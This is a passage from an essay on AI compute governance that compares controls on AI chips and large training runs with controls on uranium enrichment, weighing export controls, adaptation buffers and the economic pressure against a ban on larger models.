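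Matching an AI capability that someone else achieved a few years earlier is more like building a centrifuge plant. The site can be small and its power use unremarkable, but the builder still needs specialised machines from a few suppliers. Once anyone publishes the model's weights, even those machines are hardly necessary. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip within a couple of years.

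Different policies suit these cases. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of organisations that can build the largest clusters. She would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", in which governments can improve defences against it. Sastry and colleagues likewise suggest using the delay from chip controls to prepare.

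The comparison with diffusion and centrifuges is imperfect because a country needs only so much enriched uranium. States stopped building diffusion plants once engineers had perfected centrifuges, whereas AI developers have so far used better algorithms to train more capable models, and their data centres have kept growing. More efficient training makes it easier to hide a project that reproduces old capabilities, but it has not made frontier projects smaller.

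### Does it matter that AI has customers?

One objection to the uranium comparison is that controls on enriched uranium inconvenience a small industry, whereas AI companies sell to the public. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting what these companies can release would take a useful tool away from many people to stop a few. Sastry and colleagues accept that advanced models have more varied uses than enriched uranium. Selling to the public also gives a company cover for a secret training run.

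One reply is that uranium has a large civilian market too. Power companies buy enriched uranium for their reactors, and inspectors keep track of it without shutting the reactors down. Sastry and colleagues would similarly limit controls to large concentrations of AI chips and leave small-scale computing alone. People could keep using existing models under the kind of agreement Barnett describes, because it would ban only training above the limit and research that undermined that limit.

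This is a good reply about chips, because only a few companies buy them by the hundred thousand, but a weaker one about the models themselves. A power station can keep its customers without using uranium enriched to a higher level each year, whereas AI customers expect better models, and companies are counting on their payments to justify the next data centre. A ban on larger training runs would leave today's products on sale but prevent many of the expected improvements. The economic cost and the pressure on governments to abandon the ban would probably both grow the longer it lasted.
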